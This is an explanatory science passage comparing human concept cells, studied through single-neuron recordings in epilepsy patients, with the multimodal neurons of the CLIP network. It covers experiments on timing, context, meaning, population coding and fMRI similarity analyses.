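Concept cells start firing about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, and later still for names. Quanta Magazine explains that this is too slow for them to be responsible for recognizing objects. Damage to the medial temporal lobe, where these cells are found, supports the same conclusion. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that people who have lost parts of this region on both sides of the brain can generally still perceive pictures. One patient, H.M., could no longer form new memories after surgeons removed much of the region to treat his epilepsy.

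A CLIP neuron has no comparable delay, since the network performs a fixed series of calculations. More importantly, the neuron takes part in recognition, so changing its activation can change which caption the model matches to the picture.

Concept cells also learn new associations much faster than CLIP's neurons. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes an experiment in which patients learned to associate a new subject with one that a neuron already responded to. Neurons quickly began to respond to the new subject too, and in about half of the cases this response was as fast as the original one. This suggests that the cell's tuning had changed, and that the new picture wasn't merely reminding the patient of the old subject. CLIP's weights stay fixed after training, so showing it a photograph of an unfamiliar person doesn't change how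 its neurons respond to that person later.

A concept cell can also fire without a picture. Niediek and colleagues had patients memorize a story built from 6 to 12 pictures that had activated their neurons, then list the items in order. In the hippocampus and amygdala, concept cells fired more in the five seconds before the picture of their subject reappeared, while the patient was recalling it. Roy describes an earlier experiment in which patients saw two superimposed images and tried to make one more visible by thinking about it. The firing of four neurons controlled how visible each image was, and patients succeeded in 596 of 864 trials.

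*Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* outlines one proposed explanation, in which the cells for a concept form an assembly. A face, a written name or a spoken name activates part of the assembly, and those cells activate the rest. If two assemblies share some cells, one concept can bring another to mind, which could help link a friend to the café where you met. CLIP has no such mechanism, because signals pass through its image encoder in one direction and neurons in the same layer don't activate one another. Unless researchers intervene, the Spider-Man neuron can respond only to images.

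Concept cells may also help to store memories during sleep. Niediek and colleagues found that the cells for items in the story became active again, often together, during slow-wave sleep. They didn't follow the order of the story, although some experiments on rodents suggested that they would. The cells seem to help preserve which items belonged together rather than their order.

### Whether context changes the response

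Neuroscientists disagree about how much a concept cell's response depends on the context in which its subject appears. Hospital del Mar's *Possible Foundations of Human Intelligence Observed for the First Time* (2025) describes a study in which Rey, Quian Quiroga and colleagues told nine patients two stories about the same person in different settings. A neuron that responded to the person did so in the same way in both stories. It also became active in the same way a few seconds before the patient mentioned the person when retelling either story. Quian Quiroga contrasts this with rodents, whose neurons often respond very differently to the same object in a new place, and suggests that the human pattern could be a foundation of abstract thought.

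Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, found a more mixed pattern. They recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients, who compared pairs of pictures after reading a question such as "Bigger?" or "Last seen in real life?". The firing of 597 neurons depended on the picture, and 73 of these also showed a general effect of the question. One of the 73 responded only to a picture of a hamburger, but more strongly after "Last seen in real life?". In the hippocampus, about one in five picture-sensitive neurons also depended on the question.

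The studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, since most cells in both kept their response when the context changed. If only about one in eight cells is sensitive to context, a small study could easily miss the effect. The context was also a story in one experiment and a task in the other. Bausch and colleagues found 50 neurons that encoded particular combinations of picture and question, so the claim that the region as a whole is completely independent of context is too strong.

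### Visual features or meaning

Researchers also disagree about whether concept cells respond to meaning. Some have proposed that neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala can act as "feature neurons", which respond to faces that look alike. On this view, a cell might respond to two actresses because they have similar features rather than because they appeared in the same series.

Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the study behind this proposal showed each picture only once and counted responses just two standard deviations above normal firing, so many could be false positives. The neurons also took an average of 438 milliseconds to respond to a single person, which seems late for a visual process. Faces that look alike may also be related in meaning, so a match with visual features doesn't show whether the neurons respond to appearance or meaning.

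Arruda and Quian Quiroga's counterexample is a cell that responded to photographs of Mr. T and to his written name, and also to Dolph Lundgren. The two actors look very different, but both played Rocky's opponents in the *Rocky* films. The cell didn't respond to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. They take this as evidence of a learned association rather than a category such as "characters in *Rocky*". The responses could also fit a narrower category, "Rocky's opponents", and they come from only one cell.

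Responses to written and spoken names are better evidence that a cell responds to meaning, because a name looks nothing like a face. But only 27 percent of the selective units that Niediek and colleagues tested responded to the written name, so visual features could explain the responses of some of the others. In CLIP, too, visual similarity might explain why a neuron responds to two people in the same kind of photograph, though it can't explain a response to both the Spider-Man costume and the word "spider."

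### Single cells or populations

Quian Quiroga and colleagues emphasize how much a few selective cells reveal, but other experiments suggest that much of the information lies in the combined activity of many cells. Reber, Bausch and colleagues showed 25 patients 100 pictures in ten categories, such as birds, fruit and furniture, and recorded 4,917 units (*Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, 2019). Only 785 units met the usual standard for a response. Pictures in the same category still produced similar patterns across the whole population, and also across just the units that hadn't met the standard.

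Researchers found a similar result using a film. They recorded 2,286 neurons while 29 patients watched *500 Days of Summer*, then tried to tell from the activity when its main characters were on screen. Most single neurons predicted the character Summer's appearances little better than chance. A decoder that used all the neurons scored 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did about as well without the 46 neurons that had responded individually to her appearances, and about 500 well-chosen neurons performed as well as all of them.

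This result doesn't rule out concept cells. If 0.2 percent of neurons respond to a given person, only about five of the 2,286 would be expected to respond to Summer. The researchers also labelled only what was visible, so a cell's response to another character mentioning her would count as an error. Still, the result shows that selective cells aren't the only source of information about a person. Similarly, CLIP recognizes San Francisco and most people without a dedicated neuron for them.

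### Comparing CLIP with brain scans

*Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues, 2022) compared CLIP and other networks with the brain using existing functional MRI scans, which track blood flow as an indirect sign of neural activity. The scans came from five healthy people who each saw 50 ImageNet pictures 35 times. These scans can't show single neurons, so the researchers compared which pictures produced similar patterns of activity in the brain and in each network.

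For every pair of pictures $i$ and $j$, they calculated how different the two patterns of activity were:

$$D_{ij}=1-\mathrm{corr}(r_i,r_j)$$

In the brain, $r_i$ lists the responses of voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a scan distinguishes; in a network, it lists the activations of the final pooling layer. Fifty pictures give 1,225 pairs, each with a distance in the brain and a distance in the network. The correlation between the two sets of distances measures how similarly the brain and the network arrange the pictures. For example, suppose the distances for dog–wolf, dog–violin and wolf–violin are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8 in the brain and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 in a network. The correlation is 0.95, because both place the dog and wolf close together and the violin far from them.

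Across all the voxels in the hippocampus, the average correlation between the five people's distances was about zero, so there was no consistent pattern for a network to match. Choksi and colleagues therefore kept only the 30 voxels with the strongest responses in each person, the number at which agreement between people was highest. They justify this by noting that few cells in the hippocampus respond to pictures. The choice doesn't favour any particular network, but the result describes only a small, selected part of the region.

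The comparison covered 15 models in three groups. The multimodal group included CLIP and three other networks trained on images or video together with language. The second group contained eight networks trained only on images, and the third contained three language models, which received each picture's label as text. As a group, the multimodal networks matched activity in the hippocampus significantly better than either of the others. They explained as much of that activity as the agreement between people allowed, but that agreement was low.

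The comparison most relevant to CLIP was inconclusive. CLIP did not match the hippocampus significantly better than an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, possibly because there were only five participants. Multimodal networks as a group also had a significant advantage in the fusiform area, a visual region, so their advantage isn't specific to the region where concept cells are common.

Even a clear win for CLIP would have provided little evidence about concept cells. Participants saw pictures of ImageNet objects rather than familiar people, and no written names, so the experiment didn't test whether a person's face and name evoke the same response. Arruda and Quian Quiroga point out that neighbouring neurons in the medial temporal lobe usually respond to unrelated things. A voxel combines the activity of a great many neurons, so the response of a cell for Halle Berry would be undetectable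 in the total.
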